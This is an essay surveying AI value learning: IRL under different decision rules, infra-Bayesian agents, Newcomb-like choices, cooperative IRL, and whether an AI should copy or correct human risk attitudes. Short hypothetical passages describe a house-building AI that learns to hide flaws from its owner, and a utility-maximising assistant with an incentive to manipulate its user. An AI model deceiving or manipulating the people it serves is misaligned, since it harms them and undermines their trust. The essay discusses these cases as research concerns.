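Only the widest set contains the person's true values, and it gives the weakest guarantee. Using it would leave someone who maximises expected utility and has a $u(40)$ of 0.9 worse off by 0.3, because the AI would gamble on their behalf. The maximin chooser does well by the welfare standard but would never have taken the gamble. An AI can therefore be cautious about a person's values and still take risks that the person would refuse.

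An AI can rule out the correct values by asking questions as easily as by observing. Regan and Boutilier suggest posing their questions as choices between a sure outcome and a gamble with known odds. Wakker and Deneffe's participants, on average, required a 53.5% chance of the best outcome before they would take the gamble, when 25% should have been enough given their utilities. Offered a 50% chance instead, a typical participant would have kept the sure outcome. The AI would have concluded that the sure outcome was worth at least half as much as the best one, and discarded the correct value.

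Adding candidate reward functions eventually leaves the AI with no reason to depart from what the person already does. If a designer is unsure whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces the game value to zero, so the AI has no guaranteed improvement over the person and mimics them. If the set contains every reward function, Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies, and no policy can guarantee less than half the largest possible regret.

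A designer could instead keep many decision rules and give each a probability. Brown and colleagues' method accepts any posterior over rewards, so an unlikely rule would affect only the tail. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour doesn't determine how likely each combination of rule and reward is, so the tail's size would depend on the designer's assumptions.

A learner can assume a limit on how badly people perform instead of assuming which decision rule they use. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues tested their method for doing this on a grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. With one demonstrator, the optimal policy fell short by 0.389 under the reward function the method selected. With 20 demonstrators, the shortfall dropped to 0.043, while a maximum-entropy method's shortfall dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550. They also trained a language model to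 judge arithmetic done with five software tools, using demonstrators who each knew one tool. The model rated the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time with all five demonstrators and 64% of the time with one.

When the limits are unknown, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and gradually tightening them while checking that some reward function still nearly fits. This would detect limits so tight that no reward function fits, but not limits that rule out the true reward function and leave others.

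### Infra-Bayesian agents

The AI's hypotheses about the world can also leave out the truth. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, explains that infra-Bayesianism, a theory she developed with Alexander Appel, aims to analyse learning agents that can't assume their environment is one of their hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent applies maxmin expected utility to the set. A hypothesis might specify that the car ahead always stops at red lights and leave the rest of its behaviour open. The agent can then rely on the car to stop at red lights and guards against the worst in whatever else it might do.

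An infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case over environments, not over values. The forum post *Is Infra-Bayesianism Applicable to Value Learning* asks how such an agent could learn values, since the theory needs utilities to work out which case is worst. Kosoy proposes Physicalist Superimitation (formerly PreDCA) as an answer, and describes it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) as a hypothesised protocol.

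To find its user, the AI first looks for agents that could have prevented it from existing, meaning that its program would never have run if they had followed some other policy. This requires a way to tell which programs the physical world is running. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, provides one, a construction called the bridge transform. The AI then selects the likely user from these agents, infers the user's utility function and acts to maximise it.

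To infer the utility function, the AI asks how capable each candidate would make the user look. It gives a utility function $U$ a weight proportional to

$$\frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\left[U(\pi) \ge U(\pi_H)\right]}$$

where $K(U)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes $U$, $\pi_H$ is the user's policy, and $\xi$ is a distribution over random policies. Suppose only one random policy in 1,000 does as well as the user under $U_1$, and one in eight does as well under $U_2$. Then $U_1$ gets more weight unless its description is about seven bits longer.

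This weighting deals with some of the degenerate explanations of the woman with the umbrella. If she valued nothing, every policy would do as well as hers, so the denominator would be 1. If she wanted to get wet, nearly every random policy would do better than hers, so the denominator would also be close to 1. A utility function that rewards exactly what she does would have a tiny denominator but a long description. The formula does this by assuming that people are better than chance at getting what they want, the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann say a learner needs.

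It also assumes a decision rule, because $U(\pi)$ is a policy's lowest expected utility over a set of distributions. Consider a user who maximises expected utility and picks A from A, B and C. If the AI's hypothesis leaves the odds of the two states completely open, then under the true utilities the lowest expected utility is 10 for A, 40 for B and 25 for C. Choosing at random among the three, with any probabilities, does at least as well as her choice, so the true utility function makes her look as incompetent as possible. This reverses the usual mistake, in which a learner that assumes expected utility misreads a maximin chooser. A narrower hypothesis does less harm. With probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, A is worth 46, only 1 less than C.

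The weighting doesn't determine the unit of utility either, since doubling $U$ leaves every comparison in the denominator unchanged. An AI left with several plausible utility functions would still need to put them on a common scale before it could average over them or guard against the worst case.

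## What if the person reasons differently about being predicted or being watched?

In the examples so far, a person's choice neither affects nor reveals the state of the world. The cook's sixth egg is good or rotten whatever the cook does with it. But sometimes the state depends on what somebody else expected the person to do. In such cases, people who have the same utilities, know the same facts and maximise expected utility can still choose differently.

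### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A woman can take only an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one that holds \$1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put \$1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and nothing if it expected her to take both.

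| Her choice | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays \$1,000 more than taking one in either column, so taking one box is a dominated option. Yet people who take one box usually leave with \$1,000,000, while people who take both usually leave with \$1,000. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) compare three ways of calculating expected utility in this problem, with utility proportional to money.

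**Evidential decision theory** weights each state by its probability given her choice. Taking one box is worth $0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$. Taking both is worth $0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$, so she takes one box.

Under **causal decision theory**, she considers only what her choice causes, and her choice can't change what is already in the box. If the opaque box is full with probability $p$, taking only that box is worth $1{,}000{,}000p$ and taking both is worth $1{,}000{,}000p + 1{,}000$, so she takes both whatever $p$ is.

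**Functional decision theory**, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, treats her choice as the output of a decision procedure that the predictor has modelled. If the output were different, the prediction would probably have been different too. The expected values are again 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both, so she takes one.

The evidential and functional theories recommend different choices in another imaginary case. A lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer, which only 1% of other people get. Smoking itself is harmless and is worth 1,000, while escaping the cancer is worth 1,000,000. If smoking were a sure sign of the lesion, and refraining a sure sign of its absence, an evidential reasoner would value refraining at 990,000 and smoking at 11,000, and would refrain. Causal and functional reasoners smoke, because their decision doesn't affect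 the lesion and the lesion doesn't contain a model of their decision.

### What a learner makes of a one-boxer

*Problems integrating decision theory and inverse reinforcement learning*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, asks what an IRL learner would infer from these choices. Suppose the learner assumes that the woman reasons causally and that her utility is $k$ times the money she receives. It sees her take one box. Under its assumption, this is optimal only if

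$$1{,}000{,}000\,p\,k \ge (1{,}000{,}000\,p + 1{,}000)\,k$$

which means that $k$ is zero or negative. The learner concludes that she is indifferent to money or would rather have less of it, although she left the \$1,000 behind in order to get more. An AI that acted on a negative $k$ would give her money away.

A learner that assumes evidential or functional reasoning makes the same error about a causal reasoner. It interprets the person's choice as taking 11,000 over 990,000, and again infers that $k$ can't be positive.

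According to the post, a naive learner in effect assumes causal reasoning, but this depends on how the designer describes the problem. If the contents of the box are part of the current state, the learner's calculation is causal. If the learner instead uses past players' results to estimate how often each choice leads to a million, it gets 99% for taking one box and 1% for taking both, and its calculation is evidential. A designer could easily make this decision without noticing. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues point out in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that reinforcement learning research has largely ignored Newcomblike problems.

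### Possible repairs

One of several repairs the post considers is to give the woman the option of doing nothing and receiving nothing. If she takes one box instead, $k$ can't be negative. Her refusal of the second box rules out a positive $k$, so $k = 0$. The learner no longer infers that she dislikes money, but it still can't infer that she likes it. If it allows utility functions of other shapes, it may infer that she wants \$1,000,000 but not \$1,001,000, or that she dislikes transparent boxes.

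The learner could instead learn only from simple choices. Yudkowsky and Soares show that the three theories agree when everything correlated with a person's action is caused by that action. If nobody has predicted her choice, taking \$20 over \$10 shows that she likes money, whichever of the three she uses. The post doubts that simple choices can reveal everything people value. That doubt seems fair for goods such as trust, which exist only between people who form expectations about each other.

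Simple choices could also help the learner infer her decision theory. Once it knows that she likes money, her taking one box is evidence against causal reasoning. This evidence isn't conclusive, because she may be a causal reasoner who cultivated a disposition to take one box before the prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that a causal theorist can consistently recommend doing this while holding that the act itself is irrational. Taking both boxes is ambiguous too, because an evidential reasoner does so if she thinks the predictor is right less than 50.05% of the time.

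Later work offers some tools for this inference. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses causal models to classify decision theories, which could give a learner a list of candidates. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about inferring an agent's causal beliefs. If the agent responds well to enough changes in its environment, its behaviour reveals an approximate causal model, or an exact one if it always responds optimally. But the learner must already know the agent's utility function, and the agent's decision must not change the facts that determine its payoff. Behaviour alone can't reveal both a person's values and their decision theory, so the learner must learn one of them from another source.

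The post also suggests interpreting the choice as a decision to become the kind of person who takes one box. This gives the right answer for the woman, but it in effect assumes functional reasoning and so misreads anyone who takes both boxes.

An AI that has learned the person's values correctly still needs its own decision theory, and its training may determine which one it follows in practice. Oesterheld (2019) studies an AI that tries to get a high score from an overseer who may use a different decision theory. For example, if the overseer reasons causally and scores each choice in Newcomb's problem by its expected utility, taking both boxes always scores 1,000 more than taking one, so the AI takes both whatever its own theory is.

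### Are such choices rare?

If Newcomb-like choices are rare, a learner that allows for noise can treat an occasional refusal of \$1,000 as a mistake. *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, the abstract of a philosophy talk, argues that cases where the decision theories disagree are rare, and that changing other parts of the problem's description often deals with them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes realistic cases as plentiful. One is the prisoner's dilemma between two people who think alike. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but each person's cooperation is a sign that the other will cooperate too. Some forum writers go further and argue that most dealings between people are of this kind, because faces, habits and reputations reveal how someone will act. In many of those dealings, however, the theories lead to the same action. For example, a causal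 reasoner who expects to meet the same people again has good reason to keep promises. The theories probably lead to different actions much less often than people predict one another, and those differences are what matter to the learner.

A commenter on the LessWrong post objects that the problem doesn't depend on Newcomb's boxes, since any bad model of how people choose can mislead a learner about their values. The commenter is right about the one-boxer, whom the learner misreads for the same reason it misreads a maximin chooser. But prediction adds another difficulty, because people may choose differently when they know the learner is drawing conclusions from what they do.

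### Choosing in order to teach

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as a game between a person and a robot. Both are rewarded according to the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. This gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn.

In their example, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. If $\theta = 0.49$, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot, which initially considers every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely, would then infer only that $\theta$ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead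 makes one of each, they give up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

Making one of each is the best choice whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that assumes the person is choosing as they would unwatched concludes that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. The error does no harm here because the robot still makes the right items, but it could matter if the robot later used $\theta$ for a different task.

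Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated navigation on a grid with 500 random reward functions. Demonstrators who only pursued reward went straight to the best area and stayed there. Those who chose their routes to teach also visited other good areas. The robot learned significantly better from these teaching demonstrations, even though its algorithm assumed the demonstrators were not teaching.

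### Which misreading costs more?

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask what happens when a robot is wrong about whether a person is teaching it. For example, a robot might need to know whether it may walk on some grass. If walking on the grass is allowed, an ordinary walker is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a teacher always takes the grass to show the robot that it can. If it is forbidden, both take the pavement.

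Suppose the robot starts at even odds that the grass is forbidden and sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes the person is walking as usual, it raises the probability that the grass is forbidden to two thirds. If it assumes the person is teaching it, it becomes certain. Crossing the grass gains the robot 3 if the grass is allowed and loses it 1 if the grass is forbidden. The robot that assumes ordinary walking therefore crosses in every case, while the one that assumes teaching crosses only after seeing someone on the grass.

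| The person | The robot assumes | Robot's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches | Teaching | 1.5 |
| Teaches | Ordinary walking | 1 |
| Walks as usual | Ordinary walking | 1 |
| Walks as usual | Teaching | 0.75 |

Milli and Dragan prove that this ranking, possibly with ties, holds in every game where the person and the robot share a payoff $U$. Give $U$ two subscripts, the first for what the person does and the second for what the robot assumes, with $t$ for teaching and $o$ for ordinary behaviour:

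$$U_{tt} \ge U_{to} \ge U_{oo} \ge U_{ot}$$

The outer inequalities hold because each robot responds as well as possible to the person it expects. The middle one holds because a teacher tries to do better with a robot that expects ordinary behaviour, and the proof assumes that trying doesn't lower the payoff. Mistaking a teacher for an ordinary person therefore never leads to a lower payoff than the opposite mistake.

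The test used routes from an earlier experiment in which 60 people crossed a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the participant two points. The first group earned points only for their own route. The others, the teachers, knew that a learner would see their route and that they would also receive the learner's points. As the theorem predicts, the robot that assumed teaching was significantly worse at inferring the tile values from the first group than the other robot was from the teachers.

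The theorem doesn't predict Milli and Dragan's other result. Even with people who were trying to teach, the robot that assumed ordinary behaviour did slightly better, though the difference wasn't significant. This is partly because the ordinary model described 30% of the would-be teachers better than the teaching model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%. That drop is too small to explain the result, so real teachers must also have departed from the teaching model in other ways.

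Giving the robot a model that better predicted the teachers' routes did not help. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that better prediction can even make inference worse. In it, one model assigns the observed behaviour four times the probability that another does, mostly because it better predicts actions that already reveal the person's values. But the other model is better at interpreting ambiguous actions, the only ones whose meaning the learner has to work out.

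### When the person doesn't play the best strategy

The original form of cooperative IRL assumes that the person plays the best possible strategy. A forum analysis describes what can go wrong when the robot relies on this assumption despite evidence against it. Suppose someone wants to solve a puzzle but can't without a hint. The robot assumes they could solve it if they wanted to, so when they give up, it infers that they don't want to. If giving a hint has any downside, the robot never offers one.

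In a more worrying example, an AI that builds houses can either try to build a flawless one, which works 80% of the time, or hide any flaws, which always works. The owner would hate hidden flaws but can't see them, and so approves the house. The AI assumes that an owner who minded would have rejected it, concludes that the owner likes this kind of deception, and keeps hiding flaws. These examples are invented and come from a single post, whose author accepts that the method works despite random errors and slight biases.

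*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxes the assumption by letting the person follow any known formula that turns the values of actions into probabilities, such as Boltzmann rationality. Those values still depend on everything the robot will do in response, and the person still observes the full state. The method therefore allows for a homeowner who chooses carelessly, but not for one who can't see the flaws.

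### How people behave when a system learns from them

People do change their behaviour for an algorithm, though not always as these models assume. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 people use a music player. Participants told that the algorithm mainly used "likes" and "dislikes" pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it mainly used listening time. People who expected personal recommendations also behaved differently from those who did not. In a survey afterwards, nearly half reported adapting their behaviour to algorithms in everyday life. Some said they ignored things they liked to avoid being shown too many more like them, and a learner that treated this as ordinary choice would infer that they disliked those things.

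Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. People who knew their answers would train an AI changed them to teach it to make fair offers, even when they would not benefit themselves. They kept the new behaviour in a later session after being told the training was over, so ending the training may not restore people's usual choices.

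People who know they are training an AI don't always teach it skilfully. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports that participants training an AI to respond to offers rejected unfair ones, even though accepting them would have earned more both immediately and later. A mistaken belief about the system could also distort behaviour. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports that people present themselves as more analytical to an AI assessor because they believe it values analytical traits. To interpret such behaviour, a learner must account for what people think it values.

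The LessWrong post applies the same idea to the functional reasoner who takes one box. Suppose she knows that a learner will treat one-boxers as people who dislike money, and that it will later manage \$10 million for her. Taking one box gains her \$979,000 on average but puts the \$10 million at risk, so she takes both. The learner then correctly infers that she likes money but wrongly infers that she reasons causally. The post suggests that such a learner could make people less cooperative with each other. This argument comes from a single post, which offers neither an experiment nor a proof.

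When a learner watches someone directly, that person's choice causes the learner's conclusion, so causal reasoners, like functional ones, have a reason to adapt their choices, as the music listeners did. The two theories differ when a system learns from millions of people at once. One person's choices then have almost no effect on what the system learns, and a causal reasoner can usually ignore that effect. A functional reasoner also counts the choices of everyone who reasons the same way, and may decide that the combined effect is worth a sacrifice.

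## Should an AI copy a person's decision rule or correct it?

Paula squares probabilities when she weighs outcomes, so she would take a certain 58 over an even gamble between 100 and 36. Yet her utility is proportional to money, and the gamble brings 68 on average. An AI that knows all this can copy her rule and take the 58, or correct it and take the gamble. More precise knowledge of her utilities wouldn't determine which it should do. Its designers have to decide whether her caution is part of what she wants or a mistake in how she pursues it.

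### The case for correcting

The argument for correcting a person's decision rule is that a utility function is supposed to contain everything the person wants, including how much less a second thousand pounds matters than the first, so any additional caution seems to serve no purpose. In the blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that people who depart from expected utility have preferences that don't match their own estimates of what the options are worth. If Paula's best estimate of the gamble is its average, 68, then she picks the option she estimates to be worth less when she takes 58 instead of the gamble. Her defender can answer that an average is a weaker guide to a gamble taken only once.

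A more formal argument relies on the axiom of independence: if a person prefers one option to another, mixing both with the same chance of the same third outcome shouldn't reverse the preference. Paula's lottery choices break this axiom. She takes an 80% chance of 20 over a sure 10, but takes the sure 10 over a gamble with a 20% chance of 20 and a 75% chance of 10. The second choice is the same as the first, except that a wheel is spun beforehand. With probability 75% she gets 10 whatever she chose, and with probability 25% she gets the option she chose. Her reversal looks odd because her choice matters only in the 25% case, where she faces the original decision.

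The reply is that the wheel changes something Paula cares about. Without it, the riskier option improves her result in 80% of cases. With it, that option improves her result only in the best 20% of cases, which she gives little weight, and the chance of getting nothing now spoils a near-certainty. Someone who cares about the overall shape of a gamble therefore has a reason to treat the two choices differently.

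Supporters of independence can then try to show that breaking it leads to a sure loss:

1. Paula starts with the riskier option on the wheel, worth 9.4 to her. A trader offers to turn it into a sure 10 for a fee of 0.5. She accepts, because 9.5 is better.
2. The wheel spins. If it lands on the 75% part, she gets 10, as she would have anyway, and has lost the fee.
3. If it lands on the 25% part, the trader offers to swap her sure 10 for an 80% chance of 20. She accepts, because she now values that chance at 12.8.

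Wherever the wheel lands, she ends up with what she started with, minus 0.5. An AI that reapplied her rule at each step would pay the fee for her.

Paula can avoid the loss by foreseeing that she will swap back and turning down the first offer. But then she can't follow the plan she likes best, which is to take the sure 10 and keep it. She would also rather not see where the wheel lands before she chooses, even if looking is free, because she expects to take the gamble once she knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* lists this refusal of free information among the standard worries about giving up independence, and calls inconsistency over time the most widely discussed.

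Alternatively, she can make a plan and stick to it, which the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice. This may be easier for an AI than for a person, since designers can program it to carry out the plan. But once the wheel lands on the 25% part, Paula wants the gamble, so an AI that keeps to the plan overrules her.

Sure-loss arguments also support completeness, the axiom that a person can rank any two options or is indifferent between them. A woman who can't rank a job in Paris against one in Rome might swap Paris for Rome, and then Rome for the same Paris job at slightly lower pay. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) discuss the most extensive such argument, by Johan Gustafsson, who uses completeness to derive the other axioms. They side with Elliott Thornley's reply that the woman can avoid the loss by never accepting an option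 worse than one she has already turned down. This reply weakens the claim that every rational agent must maximise expected utility, but it doesn't help Paula, because she can rank all her options.

Even an adviser who is convinced by expected utility theory may not know which choices to correct. Matthew Rabin proved that someone who follows the theory, and who would refuse an even gamble to lose \$100 or win \$110 at any level of wealth, must also refuse an even gamble to lose \$1,000 or win any sum. Someone who would always refuse the small gamble but would accept an even gamble to lose \$1,000 or win \$1 million therefore violates the theory. Thoma points out in the abstract of a Global Priorities Institute talk, *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, that the theory doesn't determine which of the two attitudes needs adjusting. Most designers would presumably correct the refusal of the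 small gamble, but they would be relying on their own judgement.

### The case for copying

Lara Buchak gives the best-known defence of people like Paula in her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013). The encyclopedia entry, which she also wrote, uses coffee to illustrate the kind of difference between Umar and Paula. Two people each prefer one cup to a coin toss between no cups and two. One can't tolerate a second cup, and the other wants to be sure of getting at least one. Expected utility theory can explain both preferences only if the second cup adds less utility than the first, which is true only for the person who can't tolerate it.

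In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak therefore explains preferences by a person's attitude to risk as well as their utilities and degrees of belief. The attitude to risk determines how much weight the better possibilities get compared with the worse ones. Paula's squaring is one such attitude.

She argues that a person's ends don't settle this weighting. People want things to go well in every possible future, but most choices help in some futures at the expense of others. The utilities measure how good each outcome is and the probabilities measure how likely it is, but neither determines how much of a loss in one possible future a gain in another can make up for. Averaging is one answer. Other people think that "guaranteeing themselves something of moderate value is a better way" to get what they want than making something of very high value merely possible. *Risk Alignment in Agentic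 AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) quotes this passage as a statement of the view that risk attitudes are strategies for getting what one values. *Risk and Rationality* (Briggs, 2015), a review of the book, stresses that Buchak offers a rival account of ideal rationality, not a description of how people choose. If Buchak is right, an AI that corrects Paula is replacing one reasonable strategy with another.

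Briggs also objects that people like Paula lose a valuable way of simplifying decisions. Unlike someone who maximises expected utility, Paula can't settle what to do if the wheel lands on the 25% part without thinking about the rest of the wheel. Buchak replies that this doesn't make her irrational. The extra work may matter less for an AI with plenty of computing power than for a person.

Pettigrew (2020) argues in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* that expected utility can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. One way to do this is to describe outcomes in more detail. Winning nothing after turning down a sure million, for example, may be worse than just winning nothing. The usual worry is that with enough detail, expected utility theory permits almost any choice. The added detail also removes the reason to correct Paula. If having taken a risk counts as part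 of the outcome, the 58 can have the higher expected utility, in which case an AI that maximises expected utility will take it.

One practical difficulty with copying a person's decision rule is deciding how much of the person's life the AI should apply it to. Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, argue that Buchak's theory applies only when outcomes are described in full, including everything that matters to the person, and that it then does not easily account for the Allais choices it was meant to explain. They also find problems with the two answers Buchak (2017) had offered in *Replies to Commentators*.

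Say Paula is offered an even bet to win 200 or lose 100. Under her rule, the bet alone is worth −25, so she refuses. But her wealth at the end of the year is already uncertain. Suppose it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10,000, for reasons unrelated to the bet. If she applies the same rule to her total wealth, the bet adds about 49, nearly its full average gain of 50, because it hardly changes how spread out her wealth is. An AI told to copy Paula's rule could therefore refuse the bet or take it, depending on whether it applies the rule to the bet alone or to her total wealth, a choice she may never have considered.

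### Does the person lose anything if the gamble pays off?

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a cautious client whose financial adviser secretly makes an extremely risky bet with her retirement savings. The bet succeeds and leaves her slightly richer than she would otherwise have been. If caution was only her strategy for getting money, she seems to have lost nothing she values. If she minds the risk itself, or wants her affairs run in a way she can recognise as her own, she has lost something despite the gain.

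They suggest that the strategic view of caution favours letting someone else set the AI's risk attitude, while the view that people value caution for its own sake favours deferring to the user. This connection seems weaker than they suggest. Buchak holds the strategic view but still thinks that anyone choosing for another person should use that person's risk attitude if they know it. A person can be entitled to choose their own strategy even if they would be just as happy with the results of a different one.

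When a person's attitude to risk is unknown, Buchak recommends assuming the most cautious reasonable one. In her example, a driver finds that the back seat belts in a shared car don't work. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off without belts, but not to have them repaired and arrive late, even if everyone would have preferred to risk the journey. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that a cautious default also harms some people. A client who wanted bolder investments loses a chance of a better retirement, and treating that as less serious than exposure to a loss is already risk averse.

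### Correcting only what the person disowns

An AI could decide whether to copy or correct a person's decision rule by finding out what the person thinks of it. In the forum post *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong suggests that the AI start from the preferences a person's behaviour reveals and then subtract biases, counting something as a bias only if the person, at some level, regards it as one. He looks for two kinds of evidence. *Unendorsed factors* are influences people would rather not be subject to, such as prejudice or worry. *Decision desiderata* are properties people want their decisions to have but that are often missing, such as consistency over time.

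Armstrong illustrates this with choices that depend on the menu. Many people would not want to switch from apple pie to blueberry on hearing that there is also cherry, which is the kind of switch Savage's shopper made to duck on hearing of geese. But a polite guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake will also switch slices when a larger one appears, and most people would approve. An AI that had learned only that a new option shouldn't cause such a switch would wrongly correct the guest, so it also has to learn that the guest endorses this exception. Armstrong lets higher-level preferences override lower ones and stops after a few levels.

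The AI would need to know whether Paula sees her caution as a habit she would like to lose. Nielsen and Rehbeck found that many people revise lottery choices that break an axiom they have endorsed, so this approach would allow some corrections. It doesn't resolve the case of someone who endorses independence in general and also stands by each choice that breaks it. Armstrong admits that it isn't clear how to weigh the levels against each other. For example, a wish to stop procrastinating is good, but not if acting on it stifles imagination. He also worries that the AI could steer people's answers by choosing the questions, and suggests learning from data the AI can't influence, such as the person's behaviour over the past year.

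### Should preferences be the target at all?

Both copying and correcting assume that the AI should serve a person's preferences or utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt this, arguing that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, often while deciding. A person may have no preference between two careers that realise different values. Preferences also change, sometimes deliberately, as when someone practises an art to learn to appreciate it. Expected utility theory doesn't specify whether an AI should promote a person's past, present or future preferences.

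Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI should instead meet the standards of its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. In narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a journey, people are usually willing to trade price against quality or time against comfort, so a utility function works well enough. A general assistant should meet the standard of a good assistant. It wouldn't assume it knows for certain what the person values. When a choice is hard, it would help the person decide without pretending to know which option is best. It would leave room for their values to change without manipulating them, and might refuse to harm others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think companies already do something like this when training language models on human ratings, because the raters judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than whether it suits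 them personally.

They also argue, on safety grounds, against building an assistant that maximises one utility function across everything it does, because it would have an incentive to talk its user into making requests that are easier to satisfy. They suggest giving the assistant preferences within each task but none between tasks, although they say it remains unclear how to engineer this at scale.

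A good assistant in this sense would tell Paula that the gamble brings 10 more on average and let her choose. This is attractive when there is time to ask. A car that has to brake or swerve can't consult anyone, so the standard for its role must include a way of weighing risks, and the people negotiating that standard again face the question of whether to copy human decision rules or correct them. Human professions show that they don't have to choose either extreme. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that doctors don't have to order every possible test for an anxious patient, and that a financial adviser can't stop a client from putting all their savings into cryptocurrency but doesn't have to help.

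### One user or a thousand

The answer also depends on whose decision the AI is making. Suppose that each of 1,000 users would refuse an even bet to win 200 or lose 100. A developer decides how all 1,000 copies of an AI will respond to such bets. If the bets are independent, accepting them all brings an expected gain of 50,000. Each bet has a standard deviation of 150, so the total has a standard deviation of

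$$150 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 4{,}743$$

The expected total gain is more than ten standard deviations above zero, so an overall loss is practically impossible. A developer who sees all the bets together would accept them, even though a user who sees only one would refuse it.

An AI that can't bear moral responsibility acts on behalf of some human, but it may be unclear whether that human is the individual user or someone who controls many copies of the AI, such as a designer or regulator. Thoma (2022) calls this the moral proxy problem in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. In her example, a rescue centre can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would save the one, which Thoma considers neither irrational nor immoral. Over 100 independent rescues, though, the safe policy saves 100 people, while the risky one saves 150 on average and has less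 than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. She concludes that an AI acting for individuals should sometimes be risk averse, while an AI acting for a designer or regulator should maximise the expected number of lives saved.

How many repetitions this takes depends on how much better the risky option is. Thoma also considers a 34% chance of saving three people, which saves 1.02 on average. Over 100 rescues, the risky policy would have nearly an even chance of saving fewer people than the safe one. That chance would fall to roughly 2% over about 20,000 rescues.

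The independence of the bets matters just as much. If all 1,000 copies were in effect betting on the same coin flip, the developer would face an even chance of winning 200,000 or losing 100,000, which is the user's bet on a larger scale. Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that automated systems often act in unison, and cite the sudden crashes in markets dominated by high-frequency trading.

When the stakes are money, the developer could remove much of the conflict by pooling the results. Each user's share would average 50 with a standard deviation of less than 5, and Paula, who values the single bet at −25, would value this share at about 47. A strict maximin chooser would still refuse, because all 1,000 bets could lose. Without pooling, about 500 users each lose 100, and the winners' larger gains don't compensate them. Lives can't be pooled like this, so the people whom the risky rescue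 policy fails to save don't benefit from its better total.

Thoma thinks that either answer has a serious drawback. If AIs act for individual users, designers must knowingly choose policies that will almost certainly do worse overall. If AIs act for designers or regulators, companies or governments impose one attitude to risk where reasonable people differ, and users are subject to decisions they would not have made. Sharing responsibility between users and designers doesn't remove the problem. It seems unfair to blame designers for the extra deaths that cautious cars cause if users wanted the caution, and equally unfair to blame a user for the result of a risky policy that makes sense only across thousands of cars.

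The same shift can happen within one person's life. Clatterbuck and colleagues mention a coin toss that wins \$1,000 or loses \$750, which many people would refuse once but accept 100 times. A single toss gains \$125 on average but loses money half the time, while a hundred tosses gain \$12,500 on average and lose money overall only about 7% of the time. So if an AI makes far more decisions for a person than they could make themselves, their own rule may justify taking more risk in each one.

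### A representative or a tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues propose two models for designers. A *proxy agent* represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk. This suits an assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings in someone's name, because other people will treat its actions as the user's own. An *off-the-shelf tool* is meant to produce good results. Its developers choose its attitude to risk, or offer a few versions, and publish how each has performed. For example, the developers of a travel assistant might report how many flights its users missed and how long they spent in airports on average.

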